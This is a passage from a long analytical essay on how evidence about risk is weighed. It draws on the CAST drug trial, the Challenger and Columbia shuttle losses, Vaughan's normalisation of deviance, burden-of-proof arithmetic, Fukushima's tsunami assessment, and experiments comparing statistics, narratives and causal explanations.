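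Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous in several ways, including which mechanism researchers need evidence of and how much evidence they need. She defends two weaker versions and rejects the stronger ones. Medicine could establish very little if researchers had to know every step of a mechanism. But a good trial may be enough if they need only some evidence that a mechanism exists, because it can rule out most other explanations for a difference between the groups.

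The thesis also concerns the evidence researchers need to establish a cause, and a precaution requires less. A hospital can stop using a drug after a run of unexplained deaths before anyone has shown that the drug caused them.

### Why engineers distrust calculated totals

Engineers who distrust probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) are often criticizing the analysts' knowledge of failure mechanisms, though they may seem to be rejecting statistics. The total risk that a PRA estimates depends on the analysts' list of ways the system can fail.

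Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that every method of risk assessment depends on a model of how accidents happen, and that the model can lead analysts to leave out relevant factors (Leveson 2004). Most models treat an accident as a chain of events. This works well when physical parts break, but a system can also fail while every part does what its designers specified. Software makes such accidents more likely because it can carry out faulty instructions exactly as written.

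Adding backups can create new failure modes of this kind. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could cover for errors in the other. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. A fault tree that included the backup but omitted the system managing it would have counted the backup's benefit without the problems it introduced.

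Slides from AVIATE (2024), a University of Illinois aviation project, argue more strongly against probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They cite two evaluations, from the 1980s and 2002, in which results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. An uncertainty that large would cover the whole gap between the risk estimates of NASA's managers (1 in 100,000) and its more worried engineers (1 in 100).

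Some of the other criticisms in the slides are weaker. The presenter states that PRA works only if component failures are independent, but analysts can include shared causes, as in Boyer's valve example. It is hard, though, to know which causes the parts share and how often those causes will occur. The presenter also reports that every accident he or she has seen had a PRA that showed it could not happen. That is damning for those PRAs, but a collection of accidents leaves out the systems that a PRA correctly rated as safe.

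A more basic objection, from the sociologist John Downer, is that nobody can test very small probabilities directly. Suppose a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) puts the risk of a reactor meltdown at one in a million per year. To confirm this with 95% confidence, operators would need about three million reactor-years without a meltdown. A fleet of 400 reactors would take 7,500 years, and the designs would have to stay the same throughout. Engineers therefore have to rely on tests and models, and Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous of these can contain undetectable errors.

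Airliners have proved about as reliable as regulators' calculations predicted, so they seem to be a counterexample. Downer argues that such calculations cannot work in principle, and that their success in aviation depends on practices specific to that industry. Manufacturers change their designs gradually and learn from an enormous number of flights. Reactor builders have far less operating experience, so the accuracy of the calculations for airliners is no reason to trust those for reactors. On this account, a long record of failures and near misses makes a small probability credible, and a calculation adds little without such a record.

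Defenders of PRA often concede much of this. On the website *Woody's Perspective*, a risk analyst calls it "folly" to believe the numbers, but says analysts learn about a system by trying to assign values, combining them and questioning their accuracy. NASA's trial studies after Challenger support this, since they uncovered important failure modes that earlier qualitative work had missed. Defenders can also point out that engineers who refuse to calculate a risk still have to decide whether it is acceptable, and that their decision is harder to challenge because they haven't stated how large they think the risk is.

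A manager who distrusts a probabilistic risk assessment also has to consider whether its estimate is likely to be too low or too high. Missing failure modes and shared causes usually make the estimate too low, so a manager who suspects them should raise it. The Apollo analysts' estimate was too high because they made cautious assumptions at every step, and a manager who suspects the same of another assessment should lower its estimate. Neither reason for adjustment applies to a simple count of past rocket failures.

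### A plausible mechanism that was wrong

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a sensible causal account can mislead. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the heart may then produce extra beats before its main pumping chamber has filled. These beats can reduce blood flow and sometimes develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Existing drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

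Hospitals began monitoring patients for extra heartbeats in the late 1960s. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors treated the beats for two decades without empirical evidence that this helped. CAST then tested whether suppressing them reduced deaths.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, describes the main comparison. The researchers enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They assigned 755 of them to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because far more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo.

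The review gives the following increases in risk:

| Outcome | Risk on the drugs compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from an abnormal heart rhythm | 3.6 times | 1.7 to 7.9 times |
| Death from any cause | 2.5 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |

If the drugs multiplied the death rate by 2.5, about three in five deaths among the patients taking them were extra. Even the lower limit of 1.6 means 60% more deaths.

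The doctors were right that extra beats can turn into a fatal rhythm and that the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also had other effects on damaged hearts, and these killed more people than the suppression saved. A doctor who checked only whether a patient's extra beats had stopped would have thought the treatment was working.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses this history to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over mechanistic evidence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses his argument alongside a reply from Bennett Holman, who blames the drug industry's financial interests for much of what went wrong. Holman therefore thinks the case is too weak a basis for preferring statistics in general. His objection is fair, but doctors still needed a count of deaths to find out that the treatment was killing people.

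The case does not seriously undermine the Russo–Williamson thesis. Doctors had a mechanism but no good evidence that the drugs reduced deaths, so by the standard of the thesis they had not established that the treatment worked. The researchers were right to stop giving the drugs before anyone fully understood why they were lethal.

Cardiologists still disagree about which other patients the result applies to. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. Only 19% of those patients had had an artery opened to restore the blood supply, and another 19% had had bypass surgery. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning, without relevant data, to people with many other heart conditions, including thickened heart muscle, and to a related drug, propafenone.

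It is reasonable to use this mechanism to question whether the rate applies to other patients. If the drugs are dangerous because of scarring, they may be safer in a heart without scars. But doctors once had an equally reasonable explanation of why the drugs would save lives. The new explanation is a good reason to run trials in other patients, but a much weaker reason to assume the drugs are safe for them.

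### What an unexplained risk justifies

A risk is not lower just because nobody can explain it. If pumps fail at 2% a year, a manager who has never opened pump 14 should still assume it has about a 2% chance of failing this year, unless he has reason to think it differs from the rest. Wanting to know the mechanism is a reason to inspect the pump, since an inspection could show that its risk is higher or lower.

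The failure rate also helps to show how much that inspection is worth. Suppose each failure costs £50,000 and an inspection would catch 80% of failures in time to prevent them. At a rate of 2% a year, 100 pumps would have two failures a year on average. Inspecting them all would prevent 1.6 of those and save £80,000, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that a year. A manager who treats the 2% as zero because he has no mechanism would see no reason to pay for an inspection that might reveal one.

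An inspection that finds no fault can lower the estimated risk, but how much depends on how likely the inspection was to catch a fault. If it catches 80% of pumps that are about to fail, and pump 14 passes, the pump's chance of failing drops from 2% to about 0.4%. If it catches only 10% of them, the chance is still about 1.8%. Finding a fault should raise the estimate, as the damage in the recovered boosters should have done before the Challenger accident.

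## The view that organisations decide which evidence counts

By 1985 the people responsible for the shuttle's boosters had come to regard O-ring damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to explain why in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She had expected to find misconduct. She recalls in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) that the presidential commission's report made it look as if "amoral, calculating managers" had broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

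Vaughan changed her mind after studying the archives, and *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarises what she found. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had recommended flying on earlier missions despite the damage. NASA's managers had followed every launch rule. They could have waited until that afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F, and presumably would have if they had thought the morning was unsafe. She concluded that the launch was a mistake that resulted from the organisation's ordinary way of handling evidence.

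### How damage became normal

Vaughan thinks the first decision mattered most. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, found some, analysed it and judged it acceptable. They could then compare the next damaged ring with one they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Each step was small, and nobody noticed how far the limit of acceptable damage had moved. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people first treat a result outside the design as a sign of danger and then officially reinterpret it as acceptable.

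The pattern of results made this easier. After engineers fixed one apparent cause of damage, such as a piece of lint on a ring, several flights showed no damage and the problem seemed to be solved. The cold flight of January 1985 had the worst damage so far, but they thought Florida was unlikely to have such a run of freezing nights again. In mid-1985, erosion began to appear on every flight. This reassured the engineers because they had introduced a procedure to push the rings into the right position, knowing that it would make erosion more likely, and so the erosion seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

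The schedule was part of the routine too. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, and after the fourth flight it declared the shuttle "operational". In Vaughan's account, this made further developmental testing impossible. As long as the booster team had figures showing that the joint was safe to fly, it could not interrupt the schedule to find out why the joint was behaving as it did. Engineers therefore could not collect the data they needed to justify a pause without first pausing the flights.

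The information people did have was scattered. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah did not know that their colleagues in Alabama and Florida expected a cancellation, or that the senior Marshall manager was listing the people he would have to call to stop the launch. Those colleagues did not know that the engineers still objected after Thiokol's managers had overruled them.

### What NASA accepted as evidence

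Vaughan traces NASA's demand for numbers that night to the engineering culture of Apollo. Engineers could follow hunches in the laboratory, but a recommendation about a launch needed rigorous quantitative analysis. Boisjoly's worry about black grease did not meet that standard, and neither did a 53°F limit taken from the coldest previous flight. Vaughan says all but two of the engineers agreed that their analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince the managers. She thinks the standard was right for a decision to launch, but that an engineer's concern should have been enough to justify waiting.

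This helps to explain why a detailed mechanism failed to persuade NASA, but not why the agency also rejected the quantitative booster failure rates. NASA's managers wanted measurements of the part in question, such as erosion depth or a bench test result. They applied this standard unevenly, accepting engineering judgement when it favoured flying, so the form of the evidence seems to have mattered less than which decision it supported.

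The organisational theorist Karl Weick offers a reason for this unevenness. He studies sensemaking, which is how people work out what is happening in a confusing situation. In a 1988 article on crises, he argued that people who publicly commit to a course of action look for reasons that justify it, and then have trouble seeing evidence against it. Thiokol and NASA made such a commitment before each flight when they certified that the boosters were ready.

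Weick also wrote about firefighters who died while still carrying heavy tools that slowed their escape. Vaughan compares them to the people on the call, who responded to a new situation with their usual methods of attacking the engineers' analysis, insisting on numbers and deferring to rank. She suggests that the people on the call might have reached a different decision if they had pooled what they knew and worked through it together.

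### Whether Vaughan excuses the people who decided

*The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a hostile review of Vaughan's book, accuses her of portraying responsible professionals as parts of a machine. Vaughan had written that the decision to launch was unlikely to "have been otherwise", given the participants' cultures. Allinson replies that people made choices throughout. NASA chose Thiokol's joint although it ranked last of four designs on engineering grounds. NASA also flew the shuttle without an escape system, and nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings. The managers on the call may have broken no rule when they kept the engineers' objections from their superiors, but Allinson thinks they should have been willing to break one in an emergency.

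He is right that the launch was not inevitable, and Vaughan provides some of the best evidence for this. If the senior manager at Marshall was already preparing to cancel, Thiokol's managers could probably have stopped the launch by keeping to their first recommendation.

His charge that she excuses everyone is less fair. Vaughan assigns much of the responsibility to the administrators who promised more flights than their budgets could support and to the politicians who cut those budgets. She also warns that replacing a few middle managers would not remove those pressures. A manager can still be to blame for a bad decision that his organisation made more likely.

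### How the burden of proof decides a launch

Allinson and Vaughan also disagree about who should have borne the burden of proof. The engineers had complained that it fell on them, and Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* quotes Boisjoly describing the standard as proof "beyond a shadow of a doubt". Vaughan accepts that the burden shifted that night, and explains that this happened because Thiokol, which normally argued for launching, was now arguing against it. Allinson answers that the burden always belongs to whoever wants to put lives at risk.

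The burden of proof can decide whether a shuttle launches, even when the estimated risk is the same. Statisticians later put the risk of a catastrophic O-ring failure that morning at 13% or more. If NASA could launch only when someone had shown that the risk was below 1%, a 13% risk would have kept the shuttle on the ground. The shuttle would have flown at the same risk if NASA had to launch unless someone showed that disaster was more likely than not, and even that standard is much easier to meet than the one Boisjoly described.

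Better evidence may not change the decision. If the engineers had found a convincing mechanism that tripled the estimate to 39%, the second rule would still have allowed the launch because the risk was below 50%. For any risk between 1% and 50%, the decision depends on which rule applies, regardless of whether the warning comes from flight records or from a test on cold rubber. A lack of evidence also favours the side that does not have to prove its case. The 24 earlier flights could not show that the risk was below 1%, and the engineers' two damaged flights could not show that it was above 50%.

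A manager could instead compare the cost of waiting with the loss it would be expected to prevent. He should wait if

(risk now − risk later) × loss > cost of delay

Suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew counts as a loss of $5 billion, and that waiting for a 60°F day costs $100 million and lowers the risk to 2%, as the statisticians estimated. Waiting then prevents an expected loss of 0.11 × $5 billion, or $550 million, so it is clearly worth the cost. With the same invented costs, the three rules give these decisions at different levels of risk:

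| Risk if NASA launches today | Launch only if shown safe (risk below 1%) | Launch unless shown unsafe (risk above 50%) | Compare the costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Wait | Launch | Launch, because waiting saves only $50 million |
| 13% | Wait | Launch | Wait, because waiting saves $550 million |
| 60% | Wait | Wait | Wait, because waiting saves $2.9 billion |

The first rule would have correctly stopped the launch at an estimated risk of 13%, but it would also have stopped the one at 60°F, when the estimated risk was 2%. NASA lost about one shuttle in 68 flights over the whole programme, so a limit of 1% would have grounded the fleet permanently. Some people would welcome that, but the rule would bring it about without anyone weighing the value of the flights.

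Weighing the harm of a disaster against that of a delay is difficult because it requires a probability, and NASA's managers had an official one of 1 in 100,000. At that figure, no delay would ever have seemed worthwhile. When nobody trusts the numbers, a burden of proof is useful, and the relative harms suggest who should bear it. Here a disaster is 50 times as bad as a delay, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than two percentage points. Because the harms are so unequal, the people who want to launch should have to do most of the proving.

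How much those who want to launch should have to prove still matters. Allinson tentatively suggests a "confidence margin" of 85%. If that means an 85% chance of a safe flight, a launch with a 13% risk of disaster would pass.

He also points out that Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe flight because of ice hanging from the shuttle and its launch tower. If NASA had required proof of safety, this warning alone would have stopped the countdown.

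### Learning the wrong lesson from a lucky escape

Every flight that returned with a damaged O-ring was a near miss: it could have ended in an accident but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people respond to near misses. In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and their ratings of the manager who failed differed significantly from both. NASA employees and contractors responded much as students did.

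In the second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course, for example when deciding whether to drive a Mars rover in conditions that might break its wheels. According to the supplement to Dillon and Tinsley, both groups in one experiment saw data on how often the equipment failed, but only one group read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier course.

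A lucky escape provides some information, so it is reasonable to lower the estimated risk slightly. If a rover has failed on 2 of 20 similar drives, the observed failure rate is 10%. One more safe drive lowers it to 2 in 21, or 9.5%, which would rarely justify a different decision. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were revising their estimates in this way, but found that participants felt safer after hearing about near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager could therefore quote the right failure rate and still take more risk than before the escape.

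A near miss can make people complacent or prompt them to act. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used hurricanes and a storm-threatened oil rig to study when each happens. According to a PreventionWeb article about this research, people can take the same escape as evidence that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. Similarly, Boisjoly saw the soot behind the primary O-rings as a sign that the joint had nearly failed, while the managers saw rings that had eroded and still held.

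These experiments tested individuals, so they also support the view that people misjudge risk. AHRQ PSNet's 2005 summary of Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* likewise compares the normalisation of deviance to "status quo bias", psychologists' term for the tendency to stay with an existing choice. But the ratings of the project manager suggest how an organisation can strengthen a personal bias. If superiors treat an escape as a success, the people below them have little reason to investigate it.

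### The foam that struck Columbia

NASA's loss of a second shuttle in 2003 was a new test of Vaughan's explanation. About 82 seconds into Columbia's launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning, managers had come to think of foam damage as something to repair between missions.

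Engineers studying the strike tried three times to have the military photograph the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. One senior manager asked who had a formal requirement for the images, found that no one did, and ended the request. The engineers needed the pictures to establish how badly the foam had damaged the wing, but could not get them without evidence of serious damage.

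Their computer model predicted that the foam could have broken through the heat-resistant tiles. They discounted this result because the model usually overstated damage. But its makers had calibrated it on pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit Columbia. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a panel from the front edge of a wing and knocked a hole in it about 16 inches across.

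Vaughan contributed to the report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which concluded that the engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. Jones reports that the board saw close parallels between the two accidents, both of which raised the question of why NASA had kept flying with a known flaw. Vaughan told Hond that a woman in tears said "I can't believe we did this again" to her at a NASA luncheon after the report came out.

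Weick also wrote about Columbia, where the film of the launch showed only a blurred impact. He argued that people gave the impact a familiar label and then reasoned from the label instead of the film. Once managers had classed the strike as a maintenance problem, a request for pictures looked like an unnecessary expense.

The burden of proof was misplaced, because taking the pictures would have disrupted the mission for only a few hours. Suppose the managers had thought there was a 1% chance of a dangerous hole, and a 10% chance that NASA could then save the crew through a repair or a rescue flight. The pictures would still have offered a one in 1,000 chance of saving seven people, which is surely worth a few hours. The engineers only wanted to find out whether there was a problem, and they should have needed very little evidence for that.

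### The tsunami calculation at Fukushima

NASA may have been an unusual organisation, so a case from a different industry and country is useful. In July 2002 a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a long-term assessment of earthquakes along the Japan Trench, off Japan's Pacific coast. It counted three major tsunami-producing earthquakes of one type in about 400 years and judged that the next could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. That is a rate of 0.0075 a year, for which the usual formula gives a 30-year probability of 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20%. The assessment put the probability for any particular stretch of the trench at about 6%.

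In 2008, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, worked out what such an earthquake would do there. Its engineers took a model of the fault behind a deadly tsunami in 1896, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and calculated how the wave would travel. They found the water could reach 15.7 metres. The ground around the four reactors most at risk was 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO had previously planned for a tsunami of less than six metres.

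In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive at TEPCO, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumption before the company built anything. TEPCO still had no new defences against a wave that high on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The water knocked out nearly all the emergency power, the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down.

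The doubts about the 2002 assessment concerned its choice of reference class. None of the three historical earthquakes was known to have happened off Fukushima. The assessors treated the whole trench as one zone because its structure seemed similar from north to south, but other experts thought the seabed off Fukushima behaved differently. The Headquarters later graded its confidence in the location and probability as C on a scale from A to D. The civil engineers' guidance did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the government's disaster planners left it out of their work.

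These were good reasons to lower the estimate, but not to treat the risk as zero. A Japanese court later put the cost of the accident to TEPCO at about 13 trillion yen. If the company had thought there was only a one in five chance that the assessors were right about Fukushima, the 30-year risk would have been 0.2 × 6%, or 1.2%, and the expected loss around 160 billion yen. TEPCO's staff expected a sea wall to cost tens of billions of yen, and watertight doors would have cost much less. Nobody knew the 13 trillion figure in 2008, but TEPCO knew that a flooded nuclear plant would be extremely expensive.

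Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the company's executives should have acted:

| Date | Court and case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, evacuees' claims against the state | The state was not liable. The real tsunami was so much larger than the one TEPCO had calculated that defences based on the calculation would probably not have stopped it. |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' claim against former executives | Four executives had to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. The assessment was reliable enough to act on, and watertight doors and rooms could probably have prevented the disaster. |
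| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal case | The court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive, because the assessment had not shown them a realistic possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres. |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, appeal in the shareholders' case | The court cancelled the award, because the executives had not had good enough grounds to foresee such a tsunami. |

Much of the disagreement was about which precaution the evidence had to justify. The High Court asked whether the executives had enough evidence to shut down the reactors, which would have been very expensive, while the District Court asked whether they had enough to waterproof some buildings. An uncertain estimate can easily justify waterproofing without justifying a shutdown. A criminal court must also be sure of guilt before it convicts, so the acquittals do not show that waiting was sensible.

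Part of Vaughan's explanation does not fit Fukushima well. TEPCO's engineers had a base rate, a physical mechanism and a precise tsunami height from their own calculation, which should have satisfied any rule requiring quantitative evidence. The burden of proof explains the result better, because TEPCO kept the plant running while it waited for other experts to settle whether the danger was real.

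The case also shows a weakness in Allinson's argument. He writes that the burden of proof belongs to anyone who wants to change the status quo, and at Challenger the change was launching. At Fukushima the reactor was already running, so this principle would put the burden on the engineers who wanted protection. His other principle, that the burden belongs to whoever puts lives at risk, works in both cases.

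### Whether the view explains too much

After a disaster, investigators can usually find a warning that somebody ignored and a rule or habit that helped them ignore it. If every ignored warning counts as support for this view, no disaster could count against it. Jones makes a related criticism of the official reports on both shuttle accidents. He thinks hindsight made the causes look more obvious than they were, and that the investigators neglected the base rate. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, NASA should have expected to lose one or two shuttles in 135 flights, even if it had handled its evidence fairly well.

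The choice of cases adds to the problem. Challenger, Columbia and Fukushima are famous because the danger turned out to be real, so they cannot show how often organisations are right to set a warning aside. NASA accepted a great many anomalies, and most of them never led to disaster. The cases also leave out the warnings that organisations acted on. Vaughan notes that the same managers had called off launches many times before Challenger, and her explanation would be stronger if it showed why they acted on those warnings.

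This view can be tested. Researchers could give similar teams the same evidence and tell half of them to launch unless they can show that launching is unsafe, and the other half to wait unless they can show that it is safe. If both halves launched equally often, the burden of proof would matter much less than the arithmetic suggests. The view would also lose support if people making the same decisions alone, with no superiors or procedures, discounted the warnings just as heavily, because individual psychology would then be enough to explain the results.

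Records from ordinary years are a better test of this view than disasters, because researchers can include warnings that no disaster followed. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes one such study of two decades of anomalies at NASA. Staff were less likely to report near misses when the safety climate was poor, as the view predicts. However, managers who care about safety may also hire more careful people, so the climate may not be the cause.

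Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant down the coast from Fukushima, faced the same hazard as TEPCO. After the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the company raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through an unfinished section and disabled one pump, but the others kept two emergency generators running, and the reactor cooled safely. The two companies had the same national regulator, so industry rules cannot fully explain why TEPCO waited. But Japan Atomic Power needed only a slightly higher wall, while TEPCO faced a wave more than five metres above the ground its reactors stood on. The difference may therefore have had more to do with cost than with how either company treated evidence.

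## Whether adding a mechanism changes decisions or improves them

TEPCO and Japan Atomic Power had different sites, costs and evidence, so their decisions can't show how much the evidence mattered. Experimenters can change only the evidence, which lets them test whether a mechanism makes people readier to act when the stated probability stays the same, and whether it makes their judgement more accurate. The answers would help to choose between the three views. If people are wrong to give statistics less weight, a mechanism should make them readier to act without improving their accuracy. If they are right to do so, people who know the mechanism should judge more accurately. If organisations decide what counts as evidence, a mechanism should matter less than the rules people work under.

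### Statistics against stories

Most experiments on persuasion compare statistics with narratives, such as one patient's account of an illness. A 1997 meta-analysis by Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss averaged the results of existing studies and found statistics slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of about 0.10 between the type of evidence and how far it persuaded people. If half of all readers agree with a message, that correlation means about 55% agree after reading statistics and 45% after reading a story. *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (2000), by Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, repeated the comparison and also tested messages that contained both kinds of evidence, which persuaded people most.

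A later meta-analysis, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs* (2015), by Simon Zebregs and colleagues, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. This resembles Gary Wells's bus experiments, in which people accepted a probability but would not act on it. However, Zebregs and his colleagues were interested in health campaigns, where people make decisions about their own habits rather than the safety of a crew.

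A 2020 meta-analysis of 61 papers found that the relative persuasiveness of anecdotes and statistics depends on how emotionally involved the audience is. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when a threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally, but less persuasive when it was mild or affected other people. It's unclear which result applies to a shuttle launch, because the threat NASA's managers faced was severe but was to other people's lives.

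Another team pooled 65 comparisons from 50 studies, with 13,113 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045). That amounts to about 51% against 49%, and it could easily be chance. Narratives had an advantage in health messages that urged preventive action, which are probably the most like safety warnings. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) also found that narratives raised people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes less consistently, and their effect was stronger when the message was about the local area. A local figure comes from a narrower reference class, so readers may have had good reason to take it more seriously.

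Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 reviews of this research and also found mixed results on whether stories persuade people more than statistics do. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers wrote their messages. Hoeken (2001), in *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*, cites an early count of 19 experiments, in which stories were more persuasive in 13 and statistics in two. But the stories were usually more vivid than the statistics. James Baesler and Judee Burgoon, who made that count, therefore wrote vivid and dull versions of both kinds of evidence. They report in *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* (1994) that statistics were more persuasive than stories, and that vivid statistics still had an effect a week later.

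Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) found in the experiments for *Stories, statistics, and memory* that a statistic lost about 73% of its effect on beliefs within a day, while a story lost about 32%, because stories came to mind more easily. Forgetting can't explain why NASA rejected the booster failure rates, though, since the review panel kept raising them.

A story about a failure may be especially persuasive. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (2024) describes experiments on vitamin B-12 injections in which an unfavourable anecdote made people more likely to discount the statistics, but a favourable one had no detectable effect.

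These studies do not show that people generally discount statistics. They also make a slightly different comparison, since they test narratives rather than mechanistic explanations. A widow can describe her husband's lung cancer without knowing how smoke damages a lung, and a technician can explain a blocked oil line without telling a person's story.

### Teaching people a mechanism

In 1996, Morgan Slusher and Craig Anderson compared an explanation with statistics, using two messages that correctly stated that people do not catch AIDS through casual contact. One explained that the virus is not concentrated in saliva, is absent from sweat, and has to be present in high concentration to infect someone. The other described a study of more than 100 people who had lived with a family member with AIDS, and none of them had caught it. *The Effects of Causal Uncertainty, Causal Importance, and Initial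 Attitude on Attention* (Tobin and Weary, 2008) reports that people who read the explanation, with or without the statistics, changed their beliefs more than people who read only the statistics.

Those readers may have been reasoning well. When 100 people escape infection, the 95% upper bound on the risk is still about 3%, which could alarm someone with an infected relative. The explanation implied a risk of practically zero. Because the two messages supported different probabilities, the experiment can't show whether a mechanism persuades people when the probability stays the same.

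Hoeken found the opposite when he tested a forecast on 324 people. They read a newspaper article in which a Dutch mayor claimed that a planned cultural centre would make a profit within four years. In one version, he cited 27 centres in other towns, which had become profitable in four years or less on average. In another, he gave three causes of the centre's future success, including a fire that had destroyed a popular cinema nearby. A third version described one successful centre in a very different city. Readers found the three versions about equally vivid.

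Readers found the record of the 27 centres most convincing. The causal reasons were no more convincing than the single example, although readers rated them as strong an argument as the statistics. The type of evidence had a small effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. Still, in this direct comparison, a base rate persuaded readers more than a causal account of a future event. The readers had no stake in the centre and probably no firm opinion about it, whereas NASA's managers had a schedule to keep and already believed that their boosters were safe.

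In *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), Ranney and Clark studied belief in global warming, which some people resist. In their survey of 270 people in San Diego, 80% accepted global warming, but nobody could explain the physics correctly. They then wrote a 400-word explanation of how the warming happens. Sunlight warms the Earth, which gives off that energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb this light, so the energy escapes more slowly. Adding more of these gases slows the escape further and warms the planet.

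In an online experiment with 80 students, reading this text raised average acceptance of global warming from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average was still 6.44 about four days later. In a separate experiment, 38 people guessed seven relevant statistics and then learned the true values, with no explanation of the physics. Their average acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8. The explanation closed about 12% of the gap to the top of the scale, and the statistics closed about 15%. The samples were too small and too different to show which method works better, but the statistics did raise acceptance without a mechanism.

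Students who read the explanation rated their knowledge higher afterwards (5.6, up from 4.5), while people who learned the statistics rated theirs lower (4.2, down from 5.2), presumably because they had seen how bad their guesses were. Understanding a mechanism may likewise make a manager surer of his judgement, whether or not his judgement has improved.

Ranney and Clark also taught the mechanism to 63 high-school students over three days, along with either climate statistics or unrelated ones. Five weeks later, the students who had learned climate statistics retained considerably more of what they had learned about the mechanism, so learning the numbers seems to have helped them remember the explanation. In the last experiment, though, a few statistics that the researchers had picked to obscure the warming trend made students less willing to accept it.

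Ranney and Clark argue that a mechanism is hard to dismiss because anyone who rejects the conclusion ought to find a flaw in the mechanism or offer another one. In *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020) conclude from three experiments that understanding the greenhouse effect is integral to believing in global warming. On the eve of the Challenger launch, however, Thiokol's managers easily offered another mechanism, in which the secondary O-ring would seal in time.

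These experiments mostly measured opinions. The measure closest to a decision was the high-school students' stated intentions to protect the environment, which rose from 5.7 to 6.2 on a nine-point scale.

### When detail makes a scenario seem likelier

Adding a mechanism can also make people believe something false. In experiments published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. Another group judged the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because every such flood is also a flood in North America. But the typical estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake flood and 2.2% for any flood.

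Each detail added to a scenario is another condition that has to hold, so it can only lower the scenario's probability or leave it unchanged. People who judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely commit what Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

Professional forecasters have judged an event more likely when it was paired with a possible cause, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. At a congress in 1982, some forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

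The two groups answered different questions, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. The two estimates cannot both be right, but the results don't show which is wrong. People who judged the general flood may not have thought of an earthquake. If so, mentioning one reminded the other group of a real danger, and their higher estimate could have been the better one.

Tversky and Derek Koehler published a test in 1994 that helps here, because the true figures were known. They asked students at Stanford about the causes of death in the United States:

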